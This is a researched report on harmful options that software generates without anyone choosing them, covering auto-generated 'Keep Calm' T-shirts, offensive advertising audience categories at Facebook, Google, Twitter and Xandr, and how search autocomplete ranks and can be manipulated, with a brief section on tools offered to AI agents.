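# Harmful options that automated systems offer without anyone having chosen them

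## What is an option that nobody decided to offer?

Software often generates the options that people and other programs choose from. Advertising platforms compile the lists of audiences that advertisers can buy, search engines suggest queries as people type, online shops list goods that no one has designed, and AI systems receive lists of actions that other programs put together. Most of these options are harmless, and many are useful, but when a harmful one comes to light, there may be no employee at the company who chose it. A T-shirt business that failed in 2013 shows how this happens, because it used a script simple enough to follow from start to finish.

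### The "Keep Calm" shirts

In March 2013 someone found a shirt on Amazon's marketplace that read "Keep Calm and Rape a Lot", a variation on the British Second World War morale message "Keep Calm and Carry On". Solid Gold Bomb, a small firm in Worcester, Massachusetts, was selling it in a series that included "Keep Calm and Hit Her" and "Keep Calm and Kill Her". The founder, Michael Fowler, said that nobody at the company had known about these designs because a computer program had generated them. According to CNNMoney's *Controversial T-shirt destroys business* (2013), Fowler had used the program to expand the catalogue from 1,000 designs to more than 10 million.

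Fowler described the process in a public apology, which Junkee's *These ‘Keep Calm And Hit Her’ T-Shirts Aren’t Going Over Well* reprinted. He began with about 202,000 words from computer dictionaries and online verb lists. He cut these to around 1,100, and then to just over 700, because longer words would have spoiled the resemblance to the original slogan. A script joined the words to 16 endings such as "On", "Off", "Him" and "Her", which would make about 11,200 slogans if it used every pairing. The script turned each slogan into a picture, placed it on a shirt and derived the product details from the product's name. The combinations of slogan, style, colour and size ran well into the millions. The company printed a shirt only when a customer ordered one.

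Fowler had phrases like "Dream On" and "Dance Off" in mind, and he said he made the last cut based on length and appearance. He didn't explain the much larger cut from 202,000 words to 1,100, and Junkee asked why "rape" was still on the list after it.

Money is probably part of the answer. Pete Ashton, whose guess at the script appears in Boing Boing's *How an algorithm came up with Amazon's KEEP CALM...* (2013), counted 529,493 Solid Gold Bomb clothing items on Amazon and pointed out that an extra one cost nothing to create, submit or host. Popular Science's *“Keep Calm And Rape,” Plus 5 More Awful/Offensive/Hilarious Algorithm-Created Shirts* added that the seller needs only one or two lucky hits, or several thousand shirts that sell once or twice each. Paying a person to read the slogans might well be the most expensive step in a business like that.

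Someone could have checked the words and slogans fairly quickly, though, even if nobody can read millions of listings. Reading 700 words takes a few minutes, and reading 11,200 slogans at two seconds each takes a little over six hours. ChannelX (2013), a site covering online selling, complained that someone should have glanced down the list, and would not accept "computer error" as an excuse. Reading the words alone would have caught "rape". It might well have missed "Keep Calm and Hit Her", since "hit" and "her" are ordinary words that become a problem only in combination. Popular Science found a purer example of this problem at Idakoos, another automated clothing seller, which offered a shirt that read "I Love Motionless Girls".

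According to Fowler, the shirts had been online for a year and none had sold. None had been made either, so all of the damage came from offering them. Amazon removed all of the firm's products for three weeks, orders fell from 400 a day to 100, and in June a shipping problem put the weakened company out of business.

### Two decisions, and some terms

Fowler decided to run the script, chose the slogan, the word sources and the endings, and put the results on sale in bulk. Whether to sell "Keep Calm and Rape a Lot" was a separate decision, and Fowler maintained that nobody ever made it. People who blamed the algorithm and people who blamed Fowler were often talking about different decisions. Fowler's own phrase, "a computer error of my creation", refers to both the computer's role and his.

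An option is anything that a system presents as available to choose or do, such as a product, a suggested search, an audience for an advertisement or an action that an AI system can take. An option is harmful if choosing it, or just finding it on offer, would hurt someone. A generator is a rule, script or model that produces options without a person writing each one. A generated option is one that a generator made and a system offered before any person decided to offer that particular option. The option space is all the options that a system can present, including those that no one has seen yet.

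A generator can be simple. Fowler's did little more than join words together, but it could produce far too many shirts for anyone to inspect one by one. Its inputs (one template, some 700 words and 16 endings) would have fitted on a few sheets of paper.

### Where generated options come from

Many generators work from what users do or disclose. Ashton explained, for example, that Amazon's software finds patterns in what people browse and buy, then shows them things they might like to buy. No employee pairs one product with another. If customers often buy two things together for a bad reason, the software can pick up that pattern as easily as any other.

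Other options come ready-made from an outside company. The Hustle's *Who makes those insanely specific t-shirts on the internet?* describes an Amazon seller, my-handy-design, whose phone cases carried pictures of heroin spoons, toenail fungus and a three-year-old boy in a medical stroller. Tobias Hartmann, the German computer consultant behind it, had generated more than 31,000 products from a database of stock images. He had access to 40 million pictures and bought one only after a customer had ordered the case, so he had little reason to look at any of them earlier. It is sensible for an image library to hold a photograph of toenail fungus, since somebody may need it for a medical leaflet. The absurdity came from a program that treated every picture in the library as a possible phone case.

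The shirts were the result of mechanical derivation, in which a program converts one list into another by a fixed rule. Fowler's script used a dictionary, which contains words unsuitable for printing on clothing, and had no step for excluding them. Developers now use similar programs to turn a web service's list of operations into actions an AI system can take.

The same option can reach two companies' listings in different ways without anyone choosing it. Solid Gold Bomb derived its slogans from a word list, and Amazon received them from Solid Gold Bomb, an outside company. Both businesses therefore had a chance to check the slogans, and Junkee asked why neither had a review process. ChannelX put the blame squarely on the seller and regretted that Amazon had been dragged in.

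### What "nobody decided" can mean

The phrase has a literal sense: nobody saw the option before the system offered it. Fowler claimed this for his shirts.

An option that nobody decided to offer can also be one that someone approved without reading. A manager might approve a supplier's whole catalogue, or an employee might tick "select all" on ten thousand rows and press publish. A named person has approved the batch but never formed a view about any single item. ChannelX's version of the story comes close to this, since it described 700 results "selected to list on Amazon", which suggests that somebody at least had the list.

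Sometimes an employee knowingly chose an option, but no record of the choice survives, because the employee has left or a later version has overwritten the spreadsheet. Strictly speaking, this is not a generated option, but the company cannot tell it apart from one that nobody ever saw.

All three readings have been possible for the shirts. Junkee suspected that a person was involved because the violent slogans came with "Her" and not with "Him". That clue is weak, because Fowler included "Him" among the endings in his statement, and Gizmodo's *Amazon Blocks The Sale of Gross, Auto-Generated “Keep Calm and Rape Her” Shirts* lists some "Him" versions. The unexplained cut to 1,100 words is a better reason for doubt. If software made that cut, perhaps nobody read the word "rape", but if Fowler made it by eye, he kept the word. The evidence on this point is Fowler's own account, written during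 the scandal.

### What falls outside the subject

With a generated option, the system introduces the idea. When a person asks a chatbot for a slogan praising violence and gets one, the idea comes from the person. Search autocomplete falls between the two, because the user types part of the query and the software suggests the rest.

Manipulative menus are a different problem, because a designer who hides the cancel button or preselects the expensive plan has decided to do so and wants the result. Fowler did not want the violent shirts, which earned him nothing and helped to ruin him.

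This report also excludes the misuse of options that somebody chose to offer for good reason. If a customer stabs someone with a kitchen knife, there is plenty to argue about, but the shop clearly decided to sell knives.

### Why an offer matters

Anyone in 2012 could have paid a print shop to put an offensive sentence on a shirt, so a reader may reasonably ask what Amazon's listing added.

The psychologist J. J. Gibson coined "affordance" in the 1970s for the actions that the world makes possible for a person or an animal. Don Norman, who brought the term into design, explains in *Affordances and Design* that Gibson's affordances "do not have to be visible, known, or desirable". Some are dangerous, and some have yet to be discovered. Similarly, a harmful option in a large option space can exist for a year before anybody comes across it.

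Norman thinks designers should care more about perceived affordance, meaning what the user believes is possible. A person can click anywhere on a screen, so the important question is whether they think a click there will do something worthwhile. Norman considers menus relatively easy to understand because they describe the resulting action in words. Putting an act on a menu may therefore bring it to the attention of many people who would never have thought of it, even if it gives them no new power.

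Davis and Chouinard (2016), in *Theorizing Affordances*, proposed replacing a yes-or-no view of affordances with one in which objects can request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse an action. How strongly they do so varies from person to person. In an interview with Laddapong (2021), *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, the sociologist Jenny Davis named three conditions behind this variation: what someone knows about the technology's functions, how skilled they are at operating it, and how much social and institutional support they have in using it.

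The shirts fit those conditions well. Anyone who searched for the slogan could find the listing. Buying was easy because the design was finished and the buyer only had to pay. The slogan also looked approved, because it appeared in a famous company's shop, with a price, beside ordinary clothes. Generated options are peculiar in this last respect, because shoppers reasonably assume that somebody at the shop was content to sell each item, when in these cases nobody had considered whether to sell it.

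Offering an option does not mean that anyone will take it. Davis writes in *'Affordances' for Machine Learning* that affordances "shape, but do not determine" what a technology does. If Fowler is right, none of the offending shirts sold during a year on Amazon.

### Four systems that offer options

To target advertisements, a social network groups its users by what they enter in their profiles, what they click on and where they live, and gives each group a label, called an audience category. An advertiser picks one or more categories, and the network shows the advertisement to people who match. The Hustle describes a mother, born in August, who listened to Iron Maiden and in 2017 bought a shirt about such mothers after seeing it advertised on Facebook. Facebook's categories also once included "Jew hater".

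Autocomplete is a search box feature that proposes whole queries before the user has finished typing, or even started. It draws heavily on what other people have searched for. Each proposal is called an autocomplete suggestion, and one click runs it. In *Signifiers, not affordances*, Norman added "trails" to the things people use to work out what to do. A suggestion can work like a trail by hinting that others have made the same search.

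An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks instead of only answering in text. Without tools, a model suggests a list of steps "and you become its hands" (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that sends an email or creates a ticket. The application around the model gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. The model replies with the name of a tool and values for its inputs. The application then runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This loop continues until the task is done or something stops it.

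The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for supplying those tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and an application called a host, such as Claude Code, runs the model and passes its calls to the server. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (2026) describes a hypothetical server with a tool named "save_to_folder" that takes a folder and a file as inputs. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them automatically.

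Offering an option to an agent matters more than offering one to a shopper, because it can give the agent an ability it did not have. A shopper who cannot find a slogan on Amazon can have it printed elsewhere, but a model with no tool for deleting files cannot delete them unless a broader tool, such as one that runs arbitrary commands, lets it do so indirectly.

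## How did advertising systems come to offer audiences such as "Jew haters"?

Facebook built audience categories for advertisers from words its users typed, whereas Solid Gold Bomb had taken its words from dictionaries. Users could enter anything in their profiles as an employer, school, job title or field of study, and Facebook's software turned those entries into categories that advertisers could select. The software made a category from "Jew hater" in the same way that it made one from "nurse".

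### The ProPublica test

In September 2017, reporters at ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, followed up a tip that Facebook offered advertisers "Jew hater" as an audience category. They found the category in Facebook's ad-buying tool and tried to buy advertising aimed at it.

The "Jew haters" audience held 2,274 people, too few for Facebook to sell an advertisement aimed at them alone. Facebook's advertising tool suggested adding "Second Amendment", named after the part of the US Constitution that protects gun ownership, which would have raised the audience to 119,000. ProPublica presumed that the software had found a correlation between gun enthusiasts and antisemites. That is possible, but the tool may instead have just suggested popular interests to any buyer whose audience was too small.

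The reporters looked for closer matches instead. When they typed "jew h", the tool offered "How to burn jews", with two people in it, and "History of 'why jews ruin the world'", with one. Typing "Hitler" produced "Hitler did nothing wrong", with 15. Facebook described all of these as fields of study. The total was still too small, so the reporters added two "employers", the SS (3,194 people) and the Nazi Party (2,449). This was still not enough for Facebook, so they added the National Democratic Party of Germany, a far-right party with an audience of 194,600.

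Facebook approved the advertisement, which promoted an unrelated ProPublica article, within 15 minutes. The approval screen showed "Jew hater" as "Antysemityzm", the Polish word for antisemitism, and ProPublica saw similar changes when it bought two more advertisements to check. Nobody explained the change, which made the category look like a subject of study, so an employee who saw only that screen would have had less reason to worry.

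ProPublica's three advertisements cost $30, reached 5,897 people and produced 101 clicks. The purchase shows that the categories were for sale, but not everyone reached was an antisemite. In the first advertisement, the German party's category contained 194,600 people, while the other categories added up to fewer than 8,000, or about 4 percent of the audience. Most of those who saw it therefore probably came from the German party's category.

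One of the categories in ProPublica's numbers contained only one person. Facebook set a minimum size for the whole audience but apparently none for each category within it, so a single user could add a category to the menu by typing it into a profile. MarTech's *Facebook yanks education, employment, field of study and job title targeting* supposed that the offensive phrases had appeared on thousands of profiles, enough for the software to treat them as a worthwhile group, but the one-person category rules that out as a general explanation.

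*Facebook's Offensive Ad Targeting Options Go Far Beyond "Jew Haters"* (2017) reports that Slate tried the same method about an hour after ProPublica published. Facebook had removed the terms that ProPublica asked about, but Slate found 18 more within a few minutes. Together they covered fewer than 1,000 people. One was "Ku-Klux-Klan", which 123 people had given as their employer. Facebook's tool suggested many of the terms itself. For example, typing "Kill Mus" brought up "Kill Muslim radicals". Slate added the same German party to make the audience large enough, and Facebook approved the advertisement one minute later.

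It is unclear how long Facebook had offered the antisemitic categories. ProPublica found none among the more than 29,000 Facebook categories it had downloaded in 2016, but that list may have been incomplete, or the antisemitic categories may have been added later. A Facebook spokesman did not answer when ProPublica asked when they were added.

### Was there an algorithm?

ProPublica wrote that an algorithm had created the categories, and according to Slate, Facebook at first gave the same explanation. Facebook later changed its account, saying in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Facebook allowed advertisements to target "Jew haters," report says* that users may have added such descriptions to their profiles, "but there's no algorithm involved". Fortune corrected its story to match, according to a note under Pullen (2017), *Facebook Ads Could Be Programmed to Reach ‘Jew Haters’ and ‘NaziParty’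 Workers*. But ProPublica's follow-up, *Facebook Moves to Prevent Advertisers From Targeting Haters*, repeated that Facebook's algorithm turns what people report about themselves into advertising categories.

The two sides were describing the same process, in which users typed phrases and software copied them into a list for advertisers. An algorithm is any definite procedure that a computer can follow, which includes copying text from one list to another. Facebook's denial makes sense only if "algorithm" means something more sophisticated, such as a program that infers people's interests from their behaviour. In that narrower sense, Facebook may well have been right about "Jew hater", since the software did not need to infer anything.

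The choice of word matters partly because it suggests who made the categories. If users wrote them, Facebook's failure looks like leaving an abusive post online for too long, but if Facebook's software made them, the company had turned abusive posts into a product. I think users supplied the words and Facebook offered them to advertisers. Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, conceded as much in a post that MarTech's *Facebook will add ‘more human review’ of ad-targeting options* reprinted in full. She wrote that Facebook had let businesses target fields such as education and employer, and had not anticipated this use. So although nobody had decided to offer "Jew hater", somebody had decided to connect the profile fields to the advertising menu.

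The remedy also depends on how the software produced the category. If it copied text from user profiles, the company can check that text before offering it to advertisers. That check will not help when the software infers an interest from clicks and memberships, as in Facebook's next scandal, because nobody has typed anything offensive.

### Three million terms

Facebook first removed the categories that reporters had named. Sandberg admitted that this "was not totally effective", and after Slate's article the company stopped building audiences from any of the four profile fields. In its official statement that day, *Updates to Our Ad Targeting* (2017), the company blamed "a small percentage of people" for entering offensive responses and noted that very few people belonged to the resulting categories.

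A week later, Facebook disclosed in *Self-Reported Targeting* (Dunn, 2017), a notice on its site for developers, that it had withdrawn more than 3 million targeting terms. It was restoring about 5,000 of the most commonly used, such as "student", "nurse" and "marketer", after employees had checked them by hand. Facebook also paused campaigns that used the withdrawn terms and promised that people would review new targeting options before advertisers saw them.

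Until then, Facebook had offered advertisers whatever users typed in these fields, except for terms that somebody had caught. Now it offered only terms that an employee had approved, an arrangement known as an allowlist. As a result, advertisers lost a great many harmless categories, presumably including small employers and obscure subjects that a specialist business might have wanted.

A company of Facebook's size could have afforded to have someone read the whole list. At two seconds a term, 3 million terms would take one person about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. But the list kept growing as people edited their profiles, in more languages than any one employee reads, so a single review would soon have been out of date.

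Sandberg called the offer of hateful terms "totally inappropriate and a fail on our part". She said nobody at Facebook had noticed them because advertisers hardly ever used them. That is plausible, and it is a problem for any company that relies on complaints, because a rarely used option can stay on a long menu without anyone complaining about it.

The hateful categories themselves earned Facebook almost nothing. The profit came from generating the menu of categories automatically. *Google Appears to Allow Racist Ad Targeting Like Facebook, Says BuzzFeed* (Darrow, 2017) quotes the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who said the trouble was that Facebook's technology was built to discover what interests people, not that Mark Zuckerberg wanted to attack Jews. Lessig doubted that codes of ethics would restrain such technology as long as it made a profit.

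### Google and Twitter in the same week

Google sells advertisements beside search results, and advertisers choose the search phrases, or keywords, that should trigger them. Advertisers can type in any phrase, so the number of possible keywords is practically unlimited. A Google tool also suggests more keywords, based on search trends and the text of the page the advertiser wants to promote.

The day after ProPublica's report, BuzzFeed News' *Google Allowed Advertisers To Target People Searching Racist Phrases* described similar suggestions from Google's advertising tool. When a reporter typed "why do jews ruin everything", the tool returned 77 suggestions, including "jewish parasites". Typing "white people ruin" produced 14, including "black people ruin neighborhoods". The first search was itself antisemitic. The second result was more troubling because the software had changed the target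 of the insult, and an advertiser only had to accept the suggestion.

BuzzFeed News bought advertisements against several of these phrases, and Google showed them 17 times before disabling all but one of the keywords, though Darrow noted that some of those views may have been BuzzFeed's own. Google's system did refuse three of the categories that Slate had found at Facebook. Google's head of advertising, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said that most of the keywords had never triggered an advertisement but that "we didn't catch all these offensive suggestions", and Google switched the suggestions off.

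The audiences on Twitter were far larger. The Daily Beast's *Twitter Says It Fixed ‘Bug’ That Let Marketers Target People* reported that the company's tool estimated an audience of 18.6 million for the keyword "Nazi", 26.3 million for a slur against Mexicans and 14.5 million for the worst racial slur against black people. These audiences could include people who weren't racist, such as a historian or someone calling a politician a Nazi, because Twitter matched keywords against people's searches, their recent tweets and the tweets they had responded to. Many people were also tweeting about Nazis because they were appalled by the white supremacist march in Charlottesville the month before.

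Twitter's case also differs from Facebook's because the advertiser supplied the word. The software added an audience estimate and a list of similar accounts. When the reporter entered "Hitler", for instance, it suggested targeting people who resembled the followers of an account called @AdolfHiitler_.

Twitter said that it had blacklisted the keywords for several years and that a bug had let a few campaigns through. If so, somebody had decided against offering these terms, and the tool offered them anyway. When The Daily Beast tried some of the campaigns again, nobody saw the advertisements. But the blacklist was still incomplete more than two years later. In January 2020, according to PinkNews' *Twitter apologises for allowing ads to be targeted at homophobes and neo-Nazis* (2020), the BBC found that an advertiser could use the keyword "neo-Nazi" to reach between 67,000 and 81,000 people.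 The keywords "anorexic" and "bulimic" also worked, and a seller of diet pills might have used them to target people with eating disorders.

### Categories that people had reviewed

In autumn 2018, The Intercept, an investigative news site, carried out the first public test of Facebook's promise of human review. A few days after a gunman killed 11 worshippers at a Pittsburgh synagogue, it found that Facebook offered advertisers an audience of 168,000 people interested in "white genocide conspiracy theory", the belief that outside forces are plotting to exterminate white people. Prosecutors thought the theory might have motivated the killer. The Intercept named its ad campaign "White Supremacy - Test" and, according to the BBC's *Facebook sorry for 'white supremacist ad'*, said that an employee in Facebook's advertising department had approved it manually.

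Facebook apologised, deleted the category and insisted that the case differed from ProPublica's because an algorithm, not users, had created the category. A year earlier, the company had stressed that no algorithm was involved. Both statements may be true, since the earlier category came from profile text and the later one from inferences about what people liked. But how a category was created has little bearing on whether Facebook should have offered it.

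Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said that software and people both reviewed interests, but that any new ones were "ultimately approved by people", according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Allowed Advertisers to Target ‘White Genocide’ Enthusiasts*. Gizmodo reported that the "white genocide" interest had passed review in August 2018, the same month Facebook removed 5,000 other targeting options for failing to meet its standards. The company called the approval a mistake.

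Facebook also told The Intercept that the campaign technically broke no advertising rule, because it used a category that Facebook had created. The company was making the same assumption about its own menu that a shopper makes on Amazon, that an option is acceptable because it is offered. If the staff who approve advertisements also assume this, their check adds nothing to the first one.

The reviewer can be partly defended, because people can be interested in a conspiracy theory without believing it, whereas "Jew hater" describes a person. Facebook told Gizmodo that advertisers had mostly used the "white genocide conspiracy theory" category reasonably, and gave the example of a university lecture on America's conspiracy culture. Privacy International's *Facebook allows advertisers to target "white genocide conspiracy theory"* noted that about 157,000 of the 168,000 people in the category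 lived outside the United States, mostly in Africa and Asia, and that nobody knew how many were bots.

The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook decided which users are interested in Nazis* (2019) found the same ambiguity on a larger scale. A punk musician promoting a concert typed "black metal" into Facebook's advertising tool, which suggested that he also target fans of "National Socialist black metal", a neo-Nazi branch of the genre. Facebook removed the option after he complained. "Why is it my job to police their platform?" he asked the newspaper. The newspaper then ran its own test.

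Facebook had blocked the obvious words, so searches for "Nazi", "Hitler", "white supremacy" and "Holocaust" returned nothing, but the names of lesser-known Nazis still returned audiences. The audience for Heinrich Himmler was nearly 95,000, and Josef Mengele's grew from 117,150 to 127,010 while the reporter worked on the story. When the newspaper chose Skrewdriver, a white supremacist band with only 2,120 fans on Facebook, the tool prompted it to enlarge the audience and recommended Thor Steinar, a clothing brand associated with neo-Nazis. It then recommended "NPD Group", "Nationalism" and the German word for refugees.

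An employee could not have told from the label alone who was in the NPD category that Facebook suggested. NPD is the abbreviation of the German party in ProPublica's test, but it is also part of the name of NPD Group, an American market research firm. Facebook checked and said that the people in the category were interested in the firm, so it kept the category.

The newspaper's advertisements consisted of the word "test" or its logo. They cost $25 and reached 4,153 people in a day. Facebook said the advertisements would not have alarmed the team that checks advertising content, which was separate from the people who reviewed audiences. It admitted that its moderators should have removed the Nazi categories, but said that advertisers seldom used them and that the few advertisements it found using them had linked to historical material.

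In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, bought an advertisement from Facebook aimed at the more than 78 million people it listed as interested in "pseudoscience". The category was on the list that ProPublica's reporters had collected in late 2016, so it had remained available after the 2017 scandal, the promise of human review and the removal of 5,000 options in 2018. Three others on the list, "New World Order (conspiracy theory)", "Chemtrail conspiracy theory" and "Vaccine controversies", were gone. Facebook removed "pseudoscience" two days after The Markup asked about it.

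### Do these still count as undecided?

Someone probably did choose to offer the category "white genocide conspiracy theory". Software proposed it, but if Facebook's account is correct, an employee made the bad decision to approve it. The category would count as one that nobody chose only if the reviewer was clicking through a long queue without taking in the words, which might have happened. None of the coverage reports how long the reviewer spent on the term or what instructions they had.

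The Nazi names are harder to classify. Osborne's remark in 2018 was only about newly added interests, and Facebook may have generated "Josef Mengele" long before it had any reviewers. But the Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook had promised since 2017 that people would review every category. Either nobody reviewed the names, or somebody did and approved them, perhaps because they thought the audience would include people such as history teachers.

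Facebook still offered "pseudoscience" after its other conspiracy categories had disappeared, so somebody there had evidently worked on similar categories. Facebook removed at least one of them, "vaccine controversies", because of outside pressure, after The Guardian drew attention to it in 2019. My guess is that employees removed what journalists complained about and never considered "pseudoscience". But an employee could just as easily have reviewed it and decided to keep it because science teachers and debunkers are also interested in pseudoscience, and outsiders can't tell which happened.

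### Audiences from other companies

Facebook compiled its own categories, but much of the advertising on the rest of the web relies on audiences that other companies have compiled. A file from the advertising platform Xandr shows how many such audiences a platform can offer. The file dates from May 2021, when AT&T owned Xandr, which later belonged to Microsoft. Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher, found it through a public page on Xandr's website and gave it to journalists. The Markup's *From “Heavy Purchasers” of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) analysed its 650,000 rows, each of which names an audience category, known in the industry as a segment, and the company that supplied it.

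The segments came from 93 suppliers, with companies owned by Oracle providing 36 percent. Many segments were dull, such as "Dunkin Donuts Visitors". Others covered heavy buyers of pregnancy tests, people prone to depression, people who had visited mosques, and people who agreed that "I generally get a raw deal out of life". The total somewhat overstates the number of audiences, because some rows are lists of words that help advertisers avoid unsuitable pages, such as news about a terrorist attack.

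People plainly chose to offer many of the audience segments that Xandr sold. No script came up with "Birkenstocks and Beemers" unaided, and somebody at a supplier must have thought about the law before naming a segment "Vyvanse ADHD Adult Target List NO COLORADO". Other names look more like the output of a template, so software probably generated those segments. For example, "1569667_NY_Buffalo_US_Army_HLM_40m" seems to combine a number, a place and a distance.

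Xandr itself may never have chosen to offer the sensitive audiences in the file. Christl told The Markup that the platform seemed not to have taken "even the slightest measures" to exclude the most sensitive data. He inferred this from the file's contents, and Microsoft, which took the file down, never responded to The Markup's questions. The inference is reasonable, because one person spending two seconds on each row could have read all 650,000 names in nine working weeks, and a search for "depression" or "pregnancy" would have taken a moment. Christl (2023) points out in *The Xandr File* that the file contained only descriptions, and the lists of people were elsewhere. A platform that sees a supplier's label may not know how the supplier decided who belongs under it.

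Those labels can be wrong as well as intrusive. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, asked the grocery chain Food Lion for his data and found that he was in "Tough Times", a segment from the credit agency Experian that was also in Xandr's file. Experian had once described the group as older, poorer single people in inner-city apartments. Bowers was married and comfortably off, and suspected that the software had classified him by the neighbourhood where he bought his groceries. Experian said that the segments The Markup asked about were outdated and no longer available.

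Google's Display & Video 360, which large advertisers use to buy ad space across the web, also combines audiences from many sources. Until recently, its performance reports sorted them into three types: the advertiser's own, those from third parties and those from the tool itself. In 2025 Google announced in *Display & Video 360 updates* that it would expand these to ten, including "Agency", "Commerce", "Lookalike" (people who resemble an existing group) and "Unknown". Buyers benefit from knowing that an audience came from outside, but the label "third party" does not identify the company that made it or show whether anyone at Google looked at it. The "Unknown" type suggests that Google cannot always classify an audience even in its own reports.

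### Audiences without names

Google now divides its audiences into those it defines in advance and those that advertisers put together, according to PPC Land's *Google tightens Demand Gen and Discovery ad serving for sensitive categories*. The list of predefined labels can be fairly short, and software sorts content into them. Google's *About audience segments* gives the example of a video labelled "motorcycle enthusiasts" based on its content, sometimes combined with data about its viewers. Advertisers who want something else can build a custom segment from keywords, web addresses and data about apps. They then supply the idea, as at Twitter, and can combine these inputs in very many ways. Google extended this option to more campaigns in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google expands Custom Segments availability for Display campaigns* (2025).

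Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, is shortening the list of interests that advertisers can target. In October 2025 it began merging interests into broader groups, and its notice to developers, *Version 24.0*, warned that campaigns using the old interests would stop running by 15 January 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options* listed the reasons Meta had given for earlier cuts: advertisers rarely used the options, or they were too narrow, or they concerned topics that people might consider sensitive. A shorter list is easier to read, but if Meta merges a dubious interest into a bland group, advertisers can still reach the same people without the label being visible.

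The bigger change is that advertisers' choices no longer determine who sees an advertisement. Meta (2025) told developers in May that they could submit age and gender as suggestions, and that advertisements would then reach people outside those limits when this was likely to improve results. Jon Loomer Digital's *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)*, a 2026 guide for advertisers, explains that for common goals such as sales or link clicks, Meta also treats the interests an advertiser picks as suggestions, and the advertiser cannot turn this off. Meta's commercial argument is that in its own tests, reported by Social Media Today, the typical cost of winning a customer's response fell by 22.6 percent when advertisers could no longer exclude particular groups.

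In 2017 advertisers chose from groups of people listed by the software, but now they propose a group and an AI model chooses the people. The Markup's 2020 investigation included an early sign of this change. One of its reporters saw a Facebook advertisement for a hat that supposedly protected the wearer from phone radiation. Facebook said the reporter was shown it because the manufacturer, Lambs, wanted to reach people interested in pseudoscience. The chief executive of Lambs said the company had never selected that category and Facebook had made the match itself.

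ProPublica could find this audience by typing a few letters and reading what came up because the audience had a name. A model that predicts who will respond to an advertisement does not need named audiences. If antisemites were the most likely buyers of some book or shirt, such a model could learn to find them without anyone inside or outside Meta seeing the words "Jew hater". None of the evidence here shows that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect. An investigator would have to buy advertisements and then work out what the people who saw them had in common.

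## Why do search boxes and online shops suggest harmful things?

Search suggestions and shopping recommendations are easier to check than Meta's newer advertising audiences, because anyone can read them in a search box or on a product page. Both are produced in much the same way: software counts which words people type together or which products they buy together, then suggests one to people who type or buy the other. For example, a search box suggests "bakery" after "harbour" because earlier users typed one after the other, and a shop suggests batteries to someone buying a torch because earlier customers bought both.

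### From a few letters to a list

Search companies keep their exact formulas to themselves, but a typical autocomplete system goes through five steps:

1. It collects candidate queries, mostly from logs of earlier searches, and drops those that very few people have made.
2. When someone starts typing, it finds the candidates that begin with the same letters.
3. It ranks the matches. A query moves up if many people search for it, if interest has risen recently, or if it is popular where the user is.
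4. It filters out queries that break the company's rules, using a list of forbidden words, a trained model or both.
5. It shows the top of what is left, usually no more than about ten suggestions.

When the user hasn't typed anything, the system skips the second step and has to rely on data about the account and on what other people are searching for.

Search logs are an obvious source of suggestions, because past searches are the best guide to what people will search for. But Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, points out that using them also brings in rumours and insults. Logs don't record why people searched, so a search for a firm's name followed by "scam" counts the same whether it came from a victim, a rival or a customer who wanted reassurance before paying.

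### How a rumour can overtake the opening hours

When someone clicks a suggestion, the system logs the click as another search, which can move that suggestion up the list.

Suppose 400 people have searched for "harbour bakery opening hours" and 240 for "harbour bakery rats", because of a false rumour. A search box that ranks only by total searches begins to suggest both, with the opening hours first. Each week, 100 more people type the query about opening hours and 20 type the one about rats, as they would have without suggestions. Another 40 people a week click the suggestion about opening hours, but 180 click the one about rats, mostly because they have never heard the rumour and want to know what it is about. Once the suggestion about rats reaches the top, it gets 220 clicks a week and the one about opening hours gets 30.

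| | Opening hours: all searches | Rats: all searches | Opening hours: typed in full | Rats: typed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 240 | 400 | 240 |
| Week 1 | 540 | 440 | 500 | 260 |
| Week 2 | 680 | 640 | 600 | 280 |
| Week 3 | 820 | 840 | 700 | 300 |
| Week 4 | 950 | 1,080 | 800 | 320 |

The rumour takes first place in the third week, although only 20 people a week still search for it unprompted, the same number as before. By the end of the fourth week, 760 of its 1,080 searches are clicks on the suggestion. If the company had counted only queries that people typed in full, the opening hours would have increased their lead.

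Hiemstra describes the same loop in real search engines, though without measuring it. Users may click on an offensive suggestion just because it confuses or stuns them, and the software treats the click as a sign that the suggestion was good. Large search engines probably correct for some of this, but outsiders can't check how well.

### Organised searching

A rival of the bakery could have made the rumour the first suggestion on opening day by searching for it 161 times. Anyone can try this by running a program that searches automatically or by paying a crowd to search. Changing the suggestions for a famous name takes a great many searches, but very few are needed for a small business that hardly anyone looks up. A search engine company can guard against this by counting people instead of searches and by ignoring repeated queries from one address. These defences work less well against a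 hired crowd using their own phones, because they look much like people with a genuine interest.

Hiemstra cites a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues that found hundreds of thousands of manipulated terms on major search engines. The motive may be commercial rather than malicious. A plumber, for example, might pay to have their name appear after "best plumber in". Manipulation is much harder to prove in a single case. Hiemstra reproduced Google's suggestions for George Floyd from early June 2020, shortly after Minneapolis police killed him, when disinformation about him was spreading. Hiemstra conceded that it would be hard to show that anyone had planted the suggestions.

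The person who decides to promote a planted suggestion doesn't work for the search engine, so the company still offers it without having chosen it.

### Questions about social groups

In November 2023, researchers in Milan tested how Google and Baidu, China's main search engine, complete questions about groups of people (Liu, Pinoli and colleagues, 2024, *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*). Searching as an anonymous user, they entered the beginning of a question, "Why are … so", for 146 groups such as millennials, Muslims and Americans. They used English for Google and two Chinese versions of the question for Baidu. The results are now three years old, and both companies may have changed their systems since.

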